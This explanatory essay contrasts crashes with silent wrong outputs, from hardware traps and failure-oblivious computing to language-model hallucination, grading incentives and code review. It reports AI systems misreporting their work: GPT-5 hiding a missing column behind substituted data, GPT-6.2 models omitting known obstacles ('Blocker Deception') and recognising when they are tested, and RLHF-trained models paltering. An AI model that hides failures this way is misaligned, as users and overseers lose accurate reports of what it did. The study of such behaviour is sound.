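Nobody has to interpret anything in these steps. But healthy programs also trigger the trap in step 3 all the time, because operating systems often put off loading a piece of memory until the program first touches it. Such an address is on the list in step 4, so the operating system loads the missing piece and restarts the instruction. A crash differs only because the address is not on the list, and people decided what goes on it. They deliberately leave address 0 off to catch pointers that nobody has set.

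Many crashes involve no hardware trap. When a Python script tries to read a column that does not exist in a table, the software that manages the table raises an exception. Python then looks for a handler, which is code that deals with this kind of exception, first in the function that was running, then in the function that called it, and so on. If Python finds none, it prints the chain of calls and ends the program. The processor has carried out every instruction correctly, including those that ended the program.

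Division by zero shows how much a crash can depend on design choices. 1/0 has no value in arithmetic, so each language's designers had to decide what should happen. Python raises an exception. JavaScript follows the usual standard for floating-point numbers, returns "Infinity" and carries on. The C standard leaves integer division by zero undefined, so a compiled program may do anything. On Intel-compatible processors, the division instruction triggers a trap and Linux normally ends the program. On 64-bit Arm processors, the instruction returns 0 and the program continues. The same line of C can therefore crash on one laptop and silently produce a 0 on another, although each processor works as its manual specifies.

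Even on a single computer, the same bug can cause either a crash or a wrong output. Suppose a C program writes to the eleventh place of an array that has only ten. C does not check for this. If the address lies outside the program's memory, the write triggers a trap and the program crashes. If it lies inside, the write succeeds and changes whatever other variable is stored there. The programmer made the same mistake in both cases, and the memory layout determined whether the computer reported it.

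### Recognising a failure without knowing the answer

Software testers have a practical reason to treat crashes separately, since they can usually recognise a crash as an error without a specification of the program. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted test oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle compares the program's behaviour with a formal specification. A derived oracle uses other sources, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program or a second program that another team wrote independently. An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that "buffer overflows and segfaults are nearly always errors". Where none of these is available, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct.

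In metamorphic testing, which uses a derived oracle, the tester compares several runs of one program without needing to know the right answer to any of them. For example, listing every number twice should leave an average unchanged. If somebody had renumbered the rows of the doubled file, this test would have exposed version B of the housing script, because its "income" would have nearly doubled. But the tester still has to know that the program is supposed to compute an average.

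A tester can recognize a crash without knowing the right output, which is why Barr and colleagues count crashes among the failures that an implicit oracle can catch in nearly any program. The same oracle covers deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, and memory that a program has reserved but can no longer reach. It also allows fuzzing, in which software feeds a program random inputs and watches for failures. The AI agent that ran lean-zip about 105 million times could work this way because it did not need to know the right output for any of its inputs.

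The survey's definitions show what such an oracle can and cannot establish. Let G be an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, so that G(a) is true if the behaviour a is acceptable. A real oracle D is sound if it accepts only acceptable behaviour, and complete if it accepts all of it:

sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)
complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

Let D accept every run that does not crash. This oracle is far from sound, since it accepts every silent failure, but it is nearly complete, because programs that behave acceptably rarely crash. A crash is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but finishing without one is only weak evidence that the program behaved acceptably.

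Even the first half has exceptions. Barr and colleagues point out that crashing can be acceptable or even desirable, as in systems built to find crashes. They also say that one could treat human oracles as sound and complete by definition, in which case correctness becomes "a subjective human assessment". Their definitions allow this reading but do not require it. It would mean that a human judge could never be wrong, which is hard to accept after the Horizon trials.

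The practical difference between a crash and a wrong output is greatest for programs whose right answer nobody knows. The survey quotes the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker on programs that people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". If a simulation of two colliding stars crashes, the astronomers running it know at once that they have no result. If it gives a mass 3% too high, they may have nothing to compare it with. Weyuker and the logician Martin Davis suggested comparing such a program with a second, independently written one, which they called a pseudo-oracle. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because both teams relied on the same mistaken equation.

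The wrong mass is still wrong. A crash and a wrong output differ greatly in how much someone has to know to recognise them, and people can easily mistake that for a difference in how objective they are.

Programmers can also turn wrong outputs into crashes by writing assertions. An assertion is a condition placed at some point in the code, for example that an average income must lie between the lowest and the highest income in the file. If the condition is false when the program reaches it, the program stops, so a wrong value that would have gone unnoticed causes a crash instead. Whether an error in a particular program leads to a crash or a wrong output therefore depends partly on how many such checks its programmers wrote.

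### Stopping on purpose

Some engineers want programs to crash as soon as anything looks wrong. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Jim Gray (1985) recommended building systems from "fail-fast" modules, which either work properly or stop at once. When a module stops, a second copy can take over before the first has passed on bad data. Gray thought most faults that survive testing depend on timing and other temporary conditions, so the same operation usually succeeds on a second attempt. If he was right, stopping and restarting often gets the system working again, as well as warning that something went wrong.

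In a system of this kind, the whole is designed to work even when one module crashes, and the crash is part of that design. A customer whose bank transfer goes through after a restart has no reason to call the bank's system broken, even though one of its programs crashed. So a crash may be a failure at one level of a system and correct behaviour at the next level up.

The design works only if something is ready to take over. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket began when its navigation computer tried to convert a number too large for the new format, which could hold nothing above 32,767. The software had no handler for the resulting exception, so the computer shut down, as its designers had specified. They had been thinking of random hardware faults, which would not affect the backup. But the backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The failed calculation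 served no purpose after liftoff, so a silently wrong number would have done no harm. The official inquiry recommended in 1996 that sensors should never stop sending the best data they have.

### Carrying on with invented values

Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) took the opposite policy much further in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. They built a C compiler that adds checks to memory accesses. If a program tries to write outside the block of memory it should be using, the added code discards the write. If the program tries to read from there, the code makes up a value. In both cases the program continues running.

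The made-up values have to be chosen carefully. The file manager Midnight Commander contains a loop that can run past the end of a piece of text while looking for a slash. If every invalid read returned 0, the loop would never end. The compiler's code therefore goes through the small whole numbers, returning 0 and 1 most often, and eventually returns 47, the code for a slash.

Rinard and colleagues tried failure-oblivious computing on Midnight Commander, the Apache web server, the Sendmail mail server and the mail readers Pine and Mutt. All five had known memory errors that an attacker could trigger. They compared three versions of each program: ordinary C, a strict version that stopped at the first invalid memory access, and the failure-oblivious version.

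The ordinary versions crashed or were open to attack, while the strict versions were safe but sometimes unusable. One email with a specially written sender's address made the strict version of Pine stop while it was listing the inbox. The email was still there at the next start, so the user could not read any mail. Sendmail made an invalid access every time it woke up to look for work, even without an attacker, so its strict version was unusable. The failure-oblivious versions withstood the attacks and continued to serve their users, though the checks made some operations several times slower.

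Mutt's case helps explain this success. Mutt reserved too little memory when converting the names of certain mail folders. Discarding the extra writes made the converted name too short, so the mail server replied that the folder did not exist, and Mutt reported this to the user as it would any missing folder. This turned an error the programmers had not considered into one they had planned for.

Version B also supplied a number where none existed, which ruined a statistic, yet doing the same in a mail reader helps. Rinard and colleagues argue that it helps because errors in servers tend not to spread far. A made-up character in one email's heading rarely affects the next email, whereas a made-up figure in a chain of calculations goes straight into the result. They accept that their method can send a program down untested paths, and worry that programmers may become careless if they know that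 errors will no longer stop a program.

The C standard leaves invalid memory accesses undefined, so it allows all three versions. Under the standard, crashing is no more correct than continuing with a made-up value. The failure-oblivious Pine was better because it let people read their mail.

### Processors that get sums wrong

In the cases discussed so far, the hardware has always done what its makers intended. But experience in large data centres has shown that a machine with broken hardware can keep running and silently produce wrong outputs, so such outputs are not always the fault of the software or the people who specified it.

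*Cores That Don't Count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) reports that a few cores, the units in a processor that carry out instructions, in every several thousand of Google's machines sometimes computed wrong results without signalling an error. The defects often affected only certain instructions, data or operating conditions. They damaged a database index, so that some queries returned wrong results depending on which copy of the data answered them, and caused a storage system's clean-up process to lose live files.

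One core made a consistent mistake in AES, a standard method of encryption. When the same core encrypted data and then decrypted it, the second mistake undid the first and the original came back intact. A tester who checked only that decryption reverses encryption would have passed that core every time. Dewhurst could say that the core was perfectly following a different rule, but decrypting its data on any other core produced gibberish.

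Similar defects affect the training of AI models, which can use thousands of chips for months. Over 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That figure covers only corruption that somebody traced. To look for untraced corruption, Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for such defects, alongside healthy machines (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025). They made both sets of machines carry out the same operations in the same order, so that any difference in the numbers had to come from the hardware.

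The damage varied between machines. Most errors in single steps were small, but they could still push the model towards different weights from those a healthy machine produced, and on some machines the loss suddenly jumped during training. A jump in the loss attracts attention, but a model that has drifted to slightly different weights may perform about as well as one trained on a healthy machine. Without a healthy copy for comparison, its makers would have no reason to suspect an error.

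When a defective core produces a wrong result, it departs from its documented design, whether or not any user sees that result. The missing column in Python is the reverse case, a crash in which everything worked as designed. A crash therefore need not involve a broken machine, and a wrong output can be more than a failure to meet someone's expectations.

### Why a neural network rarely stops

Ordinary programs crash at points where some operation has no valid result, such as a lookup that finds nothing. The core of a neural network contains hardly any such points. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds another list b and applies a simple function φ to each result:

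h = φ(Wx + b)

Multiplication and addition work for any numbers of ordinary size, so every input of the right shape goes through. A network that has to choose between several answers ends by turning its final scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The results are always positive and add up to 1. Suppose somebody trains a network to tell cats from dogs and then shows it a bus. If the scores are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the network gives a 73% probability of a cat. Scores of −7 and −8 would also give 73%, because only the difference between them matters. The formula cannot indicate that the picture shows neither animal.

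A language model works in the same way, with a probability for every item in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This software crashes if the text is too long or the memory runs out, but neither failure depends on whether the model can answer the question. A model can produce the words "I don't know", but it does so by the same process as any other words, and only if its training has made them likely enough. Nothing in the arithmetic corresponds to the error Python raises when a column is missing, so a false answer doesn't trigger an error any more than a true one does.

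Engineers can add an external check, such as rejecting any picture whose highest probability is below 90%. That would catch this bus but might miss other errors, and a person has to choose the threshold.

### Missing columns and missing files

Language models that write code can also remove the crash signal from ordinary programs. Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models, tested this for IEEE Spectrum in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (January 2026). A short Python script loaded a table and tried to add 1 to the column "index_value", which did not exist. Twiss gave the resulting error message to several models, asked them to fix the error, and told them to return only finished code without comments. No code could fix this because the data was missing, so a useful reply would have pointed that out or helped to find the cause.

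Twiss ran the test ten times on each model. GPT-4 mostly explained that the column was probably missing or wrote code that would report the problem. GPT-4.1 usually printed the names of the existing columns so that the user could check them. GPT-5 always added 1 to the row numbers instead. Its code ran without an error and filled the new column with numbers unrelated to what the user wanted. This is almost exactly the fallback in version B.

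Twiss suspects that training is responsible. If developers reward a model when users accept its code, and users tend to accept code that runs, the model will learn to avoid error messages by any means. The explanation is plausible, but the test does not establish it. The test also used only one task, which was impossible, and its ban on comments discouraged the most helpful reply.

The models that Twiss names are also old. *November Inflection* (2026) dates a turning point in AI-assisted programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2, both newer than those models. Its author, a programmer for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand around then. Better models may make fewer such substitutions. But people who no longer write the code are presumably also less likely to read it, and a substitution like GPT-5's, though easy to spot in the code,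 is hard to spot in the output.

More recent models show a related problem in their reports on their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models did about as well on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them, such as a missing file.

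Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that, according to the summary in OpenAI's safety documentation, the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles". An obstacle is known when, for example, an agent tries to open a file that does not exist and gets an error from the operating system. The failure becomes silent when the agent later writes a report that omits it. An operator reading the full record of the agent's commands could see an obvious failure where the user, who reads only the report, sees a finished task.

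OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception", a stronger term than omission. Whether a model deceives anyone depends on what aims one is willing to attribute to it, but the user lacks the same information either way. Mowshowitz also expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If it reports obstacles more readily when it recognises a test, the tests will understate how often it omits them in actual use.

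OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An agent that has received an error message can report it when told to, but Google's defective cores gave no signal that anyone could have passed on, so such instructions would not have helped there.

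## Whether a language model malfunctions when its answer is false

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open language model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. They report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the right date is in autumn. Computer scientists call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a fluent output that is false or unsupported and presented as fact.

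### One wrong birthday, three standards

The chips that computed the answer "15 June" multiplied and added numbers as the network's weights required, and software picked each piece of the answer at random from the resulting probabilities. Unless a chip was defective, every step was correct. A second machine with the same weights and the same random choices would have produced the same date.

The developers had adjusted those weights first to make the model predict text well and then to increase its reward. "15 June" is a valid date in the requested format, and if Kalai's birthday never appeared in the training data, nothing there would make that date less likely than any other, so the answer is fine as a prediction of likely text. Guessing also made sense if training rewarded only right answers, because a guess might be right and "I don't know" would receive no reward.

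But the chatbot failed as a product, because people use chatbots to get true answers, and this user had asked for a date only if the model had the right one.

So "it worked" can be true of the arithmetic and the training objective but false of the product. In Zave and Jackson's schema, the specification S is to produce likely text, and the requirement R is that the answers be true. Meeting S satisfies R only when likely text is true, as it is for the capital of France but not for Kalai's birthday. Those who think software never malfunctions can call this a design error, because the developers chose an objective that only sometimes matches the truth.

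### Why low loss does not imply true statements

During pretraining, the stage of next-word prediction, a language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each successive word:

p̂(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to what people wrote. It doesn't measure whether those texts are true, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in them aren't labelled true or false. If many people have written the same falsehood, predicting it lowers the loss.

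Even perfectly accurate training text would not solve the problem. Suppose a model has to predict the birthday in an obituary of somebody who did not appear in its training data. Its best policy is to give each of the 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. If it put all its probability on one date, the loss would be infinite whenever that date was wrong. If it gave half its probability to "date unknown", the loss would rise to about 6.6, because obituaries normally give a date.

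The even spread of probabilities is therefore the best possible prediction. But when software picks one date from it and prints only that date, the answer is wrong 364 times out of 365, and the reader no longer sees the uncertainty that the probabilities expressed.

### Generating answers and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues generalise this with a link to classification. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then they imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are random errors, and somebody has to tell which is which. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their theorem connects the two tasks:

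err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own texts score above the threshold with how often real texts do.

An unknown birthday has one valid date and 364 errors. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test items, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date scores above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

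The theorem also helps predict which errors a pretrained model will make. Misspellings are rare because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Isolated facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

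Models also give false answers when the relevant information was probably in their training text. Authors advertise their publications widely, so most references should appear there many times, yet models have often invented them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. A poor fit between model and task can also explain why, in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Such models receive a word in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and correctly counted one.

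Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already shown that well-calibrated pretrained models are bound to get some arbitrary facts wrong. This result does not apply to every language model. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that would never hallucinate, because it looks questions up in a fixed list, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". However, it would predict human text very poorly. So for isolated facts, the standards of truth and prediction conflict, and a model that predicts text as well as possible will give some false answers. Developers who want a truthful product have to move the model away from the prediction objective in later training.

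### What a grader rewards

Later training reduces false answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests counteract this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero.

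Now suppose a wrong answer costs three points, and the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Answering has an expected score of

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

and abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. With no penalty the expected score is 0.6, and it should guess. In general, if a wrong answer costs L points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

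| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 60% | Better choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

OpenAI's own results show that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4, both lower than the 0 for answering "I don't know" every time.

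In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested whether grading discourages a remedy for false answers. The remedy was to have a model answer twice and to withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all now about a year old. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while its average score with a one-point penalty for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A company that judged the remedy by accuracy would have rejected it.

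They then added the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. The remedy now improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of withholding one, so the improvement there is less impressive. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points. This is more striking, because the questions stated the penalty and the models still answered too often.

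This is good evidence that grading by accuracy penalises caution. It doesn't show how much of the present problem comes from grading, which depends on how companies train and choose between their models. If training can give a network functions of its own, as selection theories of function allow, guessing may well be one of them.

### What current hallucination rates count

Newer models still guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, on AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in late October, reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

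These figures do not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. The rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. Of the remaining questions, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still be right more often than other models. Astra, for example, was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 80 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 8, so its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%. The second gets 20 right and 16 wrong and abstains on 64, so its rate is 16/80, or 20%. The second model's rate is much lower, but 44% of the answers it gives are false, compared with 13% for the first.

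The rate measures what happens when a model lacks the right answer, which matters to a user who cannot check. It can't distinguish a blind guess from a falsehood the model learned from its training text, since both count as wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) does give some weight to abstaining, since the current version of its overall index gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

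### Whether "hallucination" names an error

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, an ordinary kind of error. Others think the word "hallucination" wrongly suggests a breakdown. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that a person's hallucination is a disturbance of perception, whereas nothing we know of in a language model corresponds to such a mental state. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) goes further, arguing that true and false outputs come from the same process and that one cannot meaningfully separate them "because there is no algorithm for truth".

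True and false answers do come from the same process, which matches the verdict on the arithmetic. But a student who guesses at two exam questions also uses the same process for both, and one of the answers can still be wrong. The claim that nothing separates true outputs from false ones is also too strong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at one person's birthday, which it would hardly have done for Einstein's. Asking the model twice relies on this difference in consistency, and it cut errors in all four models. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was accurate. Developers can use these signals, although they don't amount to an algorithm for truth.

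People who agree that hallucinations are errors may still disagree about which outputs are hallucinations. Šekrst describes a common distinction between outputs that contradict a source and outputs that the source doesn't support. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and a summary gives 2021, the summary contradicts it. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, the addition may be true, but some definitions still count it as a hallucination. Likewise, a lucky guess at a birthday would match the birth certificate but still be a hallucination to anyone who judges an answer by where it came from. Version B of the housing script raised the same problem, because it could have printed the right median by chance.

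### Indifference to truth

In their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. According to *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a critical reply, they distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is mere indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an intent to deceive people about what the speaker is doing. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

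The reply objects to applying Frankfurt's category to language models at all. Frankfurt's words, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, give this objection some support, because his bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is up to, which requires a speaker with aims. Soft bullshit doesn't require aims, but that makes it a very broad category. A pocket calculator is also indifferent to truth and gets its sums right, so indifference alone can't explain why an answer is false.

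The charge is more useful when applied to what training rewards. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards fluent, helpful and pleasant-sounding answers, and so never pushes the model towards truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of indifference to truth and finds that such training is associated with greater indifference. The training also increased "paltering", or misleading people with true statements.

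Truth seems to play some part in the reward, since people who compare answers sometimes notice that one is false. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which human feedback made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a model can repeat fewer myths after such training and still mislead more often by leaving things out.

Even if the charge describes language models accurately, it does little to distinguish the wrong birthday from a correct answer. If the model is indifferent to truth, it was just as indifferent when it correctly named the capital of France. The charge also doesn't fit everything a chatbot produces. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that people don't expect an apology to track the truth as an assertion should. If the user complains about "15 June" and the chatbot apologises, the apology may be worthless, but it isn't false in the way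 the date was.

### The part played by a trusting reader

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) conclude that error is "not solely a property of model behavior" and that plausible text and human shortcuts produce it together. They had people assess answers from several anonymised language models in three rounds, with changing tasks and forms of assessment. The assessors often confused one criterion with another, such as correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted false but well-written answers as credible.

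This account convincingly explains how people come to believe false answers, but an answer can be false even if nobody believes it. "15 June" was wrong even though Kalai presumably knows his own birthday and would not have believed it. If trust were part of the error, the same sentence would be an error when a careless reader saw it but not when a careful reader did, and developers could reduce errors by making users more suspicious.

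Sometimes the user does help determine whether an answer is wrong. Kalai and colleagues imagine somebody who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. Every sentence in the answer may be true. Their definition of an error does not cover this case, because it depends only on the question and the answer, and neither shows what the user had in mind. The housing office had the same problem when it needed a median and received a correct mean. The user's purpose makes the answer wrong here, whether or not the user trusted it.

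### Behaviour documents as specifications

If the training objective does not express what a chatbot is for, its purpose has to be set out somewhere else. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are published documents that describe how the companies' models should behave. OpenAI says that, under the Model Spec, it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong.

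This looks like a specification in Turner's sense. When a model gives confident false answers, OpenAI tries to change the model rather than the document. If one of its models had answered "15 June", OpenAI could not have defended the answer by saying that the arithmetic was correct or that the text was likely.

The document still leaves open how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, describe its guidance as only a vague ranking in which a right answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. If a right answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, penalties of one point and three points for a wrong answer both fit the ranking. But when an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model should give it under the one-point penalty and not under the three-point penalty. The break-even penalty is 1.5 points,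 and the ranking doesn't determine whether the penalty for a given question should be higher or lower.

No single number would suit every question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but inventing the capacity of a lift could injure someone, particularly if the figure is too high. An open rubric lets the person asking supply the missing number, but as Kalai and colleagues admit, people rarely do that in ordinary use. The model's training then determines how cautious it is, and its developers may never have chosen that level deliberately.

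### A false answer from a model that meets its requirement

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) doubt that "correct" is the right word for a learned model. They compare tax software with a system that writes captions for pictures. A tax return is either right or wrong, and a single wrong one reveals a bug. Nobody can write down what makes a caption correct, which is why engineers use machine learning for it. One system they discuss captioned a picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake" when there was no blender. All three of its learned parts had contributed, and none was clearly to blame. Engineers expect some wrong outputs from such a system. According to the paper, they therefore judge how well a model fits the problem, usually by its accuracy on a sample.

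The comparison works less well for birthdays. A date of birth is as definite as a tax bill, so whether "15 June" is correct isn't a matter of taste, even though the chatbot as a whole has no written specification. The comparison still holds in that nobody expects a learned model to be right about everything, so one wrong output is weak evidence that the model as a whole is malfunctioning.

Aviation engineers can count every incorrect response from a neural network as a failure and limit how often failures may occur. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, takes this approach with a network that looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. Pai defines the network's failure probability much as Ladkin and Littlewood do for ordinary programs. In Pai's example, the component may miss signs at a rate of at most 2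 in 10,000 flights. It examines twelve images in a row and confirms a sign once enough of them show it, so the network can fail on one image without the component missing the sign.

By this method, the wrong birthday is a failure whatever the model's overall record. Whether the model is fit for use is a separate question, which requires a limit on how often such failures may happen. A chatbot that answers only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right, and judges its chances accurately, may still be wrong in up to one answer in ten while following its instructions every time. A user couldn't tell from a false answer alone that it was false, and the only protection would be knowing how often the chatbot is wrong.

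## How well people, tests and AI judges can tell what works

To find out how often a chatbot is wrong, somebody has to mark its answers. Answers about birthdays can be checked against a register of births, but most software has to be judged by people, by tests that people have written or, increasingly, by other AI models. If competent people who share a standard keep reaching different verdicts, it is harder to believe that the standard settles whether the software works. And if a machine can apply the standard as reliably as those people do, then setting the standard is the only part that could be purely human.

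### Bugs that were not bugs

Software projects keep databases in which users and developers report problems and label each report as a bug, a feature request or something else. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, checked the labels of 7,401 reports from five open-source Java projects. They read each report and its discussion, looked at the code change if the problem was still unclear, and chose a category using written rules. By these rules, 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs did not describe bugs, and the share ranged from 25% to 41% across the projects. Some of these reports asked for improvements or new features, and others led only to a change in the documentation.

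The study included only reports that developers had accepted and resolved, so in every case the developers agreed that something should change. The label recorded whether somebody thought the old behaviour was wrong or merely something to improve.

Someone reported that the web server Tomcat ignored a setting called "compressableMimeTypes". The developers corrected the spelling in the documentation and left the program alone, so Herzig and colleagues counted the report as a documentation request. In Turner's terms, the developers treated the program as having authority over its description. If they had changed the program instead, the report would apparently have counted as an improvement request, still not a bug, because the study's rules class changes that bring a feature into line with its specification or documentation as improvements. Anyone who equates working with meeting a specification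 would call such a mismatch a typical bug. The figure of 33.8% therefore depends heavily on the rules, and Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that other rules would have given other results.

Some of the mislabelling happens without any disagreement, because many databases label new reports as bugs by default and developers have little reason to correct the label once they have solved the problem. Herzig and colleagues also suspect that users call anything that disappoints them a bug, whereas developers distinguish between kinds of repair.

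People agreed much more once they had written rules. After Herzig relabelled 3,093 reports, Just classified them again without seeing Herzig's choices. They disagreed on 340 reports, or 11%, so their agreement was 89%, not the 94% the paper reports. This is still high, although Just knew that Herzig had rejected the original labels, and nobody rechecked the reports whose labels Herzig had accepted.

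Later studies have found very different rates of mislabelled bug reports. In *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), two researchers independently checked 11,295 reports labelled as bugs, and a committee of three settled their disagreements. In the median project, 42.3% of the labels were wrong. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) estimates 10–15% for its own collection and cites a study of the MySQL database that found about 1%. The studies almost certainly counted different things, and *A Bug or a Suggestion?* warns that reviewers may hold different standards. According to *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021), novices are more likely than experienced developers to mislabel a report. So developers seem to learn something about what counts as a bug, even if it is only a project's conventions.

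Together, these studies are good evidence that people disagree about which standard to use, but much weaker evidence that people who have settled on one cannot apply it consistently.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Open-source projects usually accept new code through pull requests, proposed changes that a maintainer can merge or send back. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 past problems from such projects for an AI agent to solve. A solution counts if it passes automatic tests.

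METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models. Most of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

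METR treats this as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

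Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code: it did not solve the problem, it broke something else in the project, or it was poorly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only the first two are about what the program does. A maintainer may refuse a long-winded patch that gives the right output every time, because somebody will have to read and change it later. The 24-point gap therefore reflects both errors that the tests missed and qualities they were not designed to measure.

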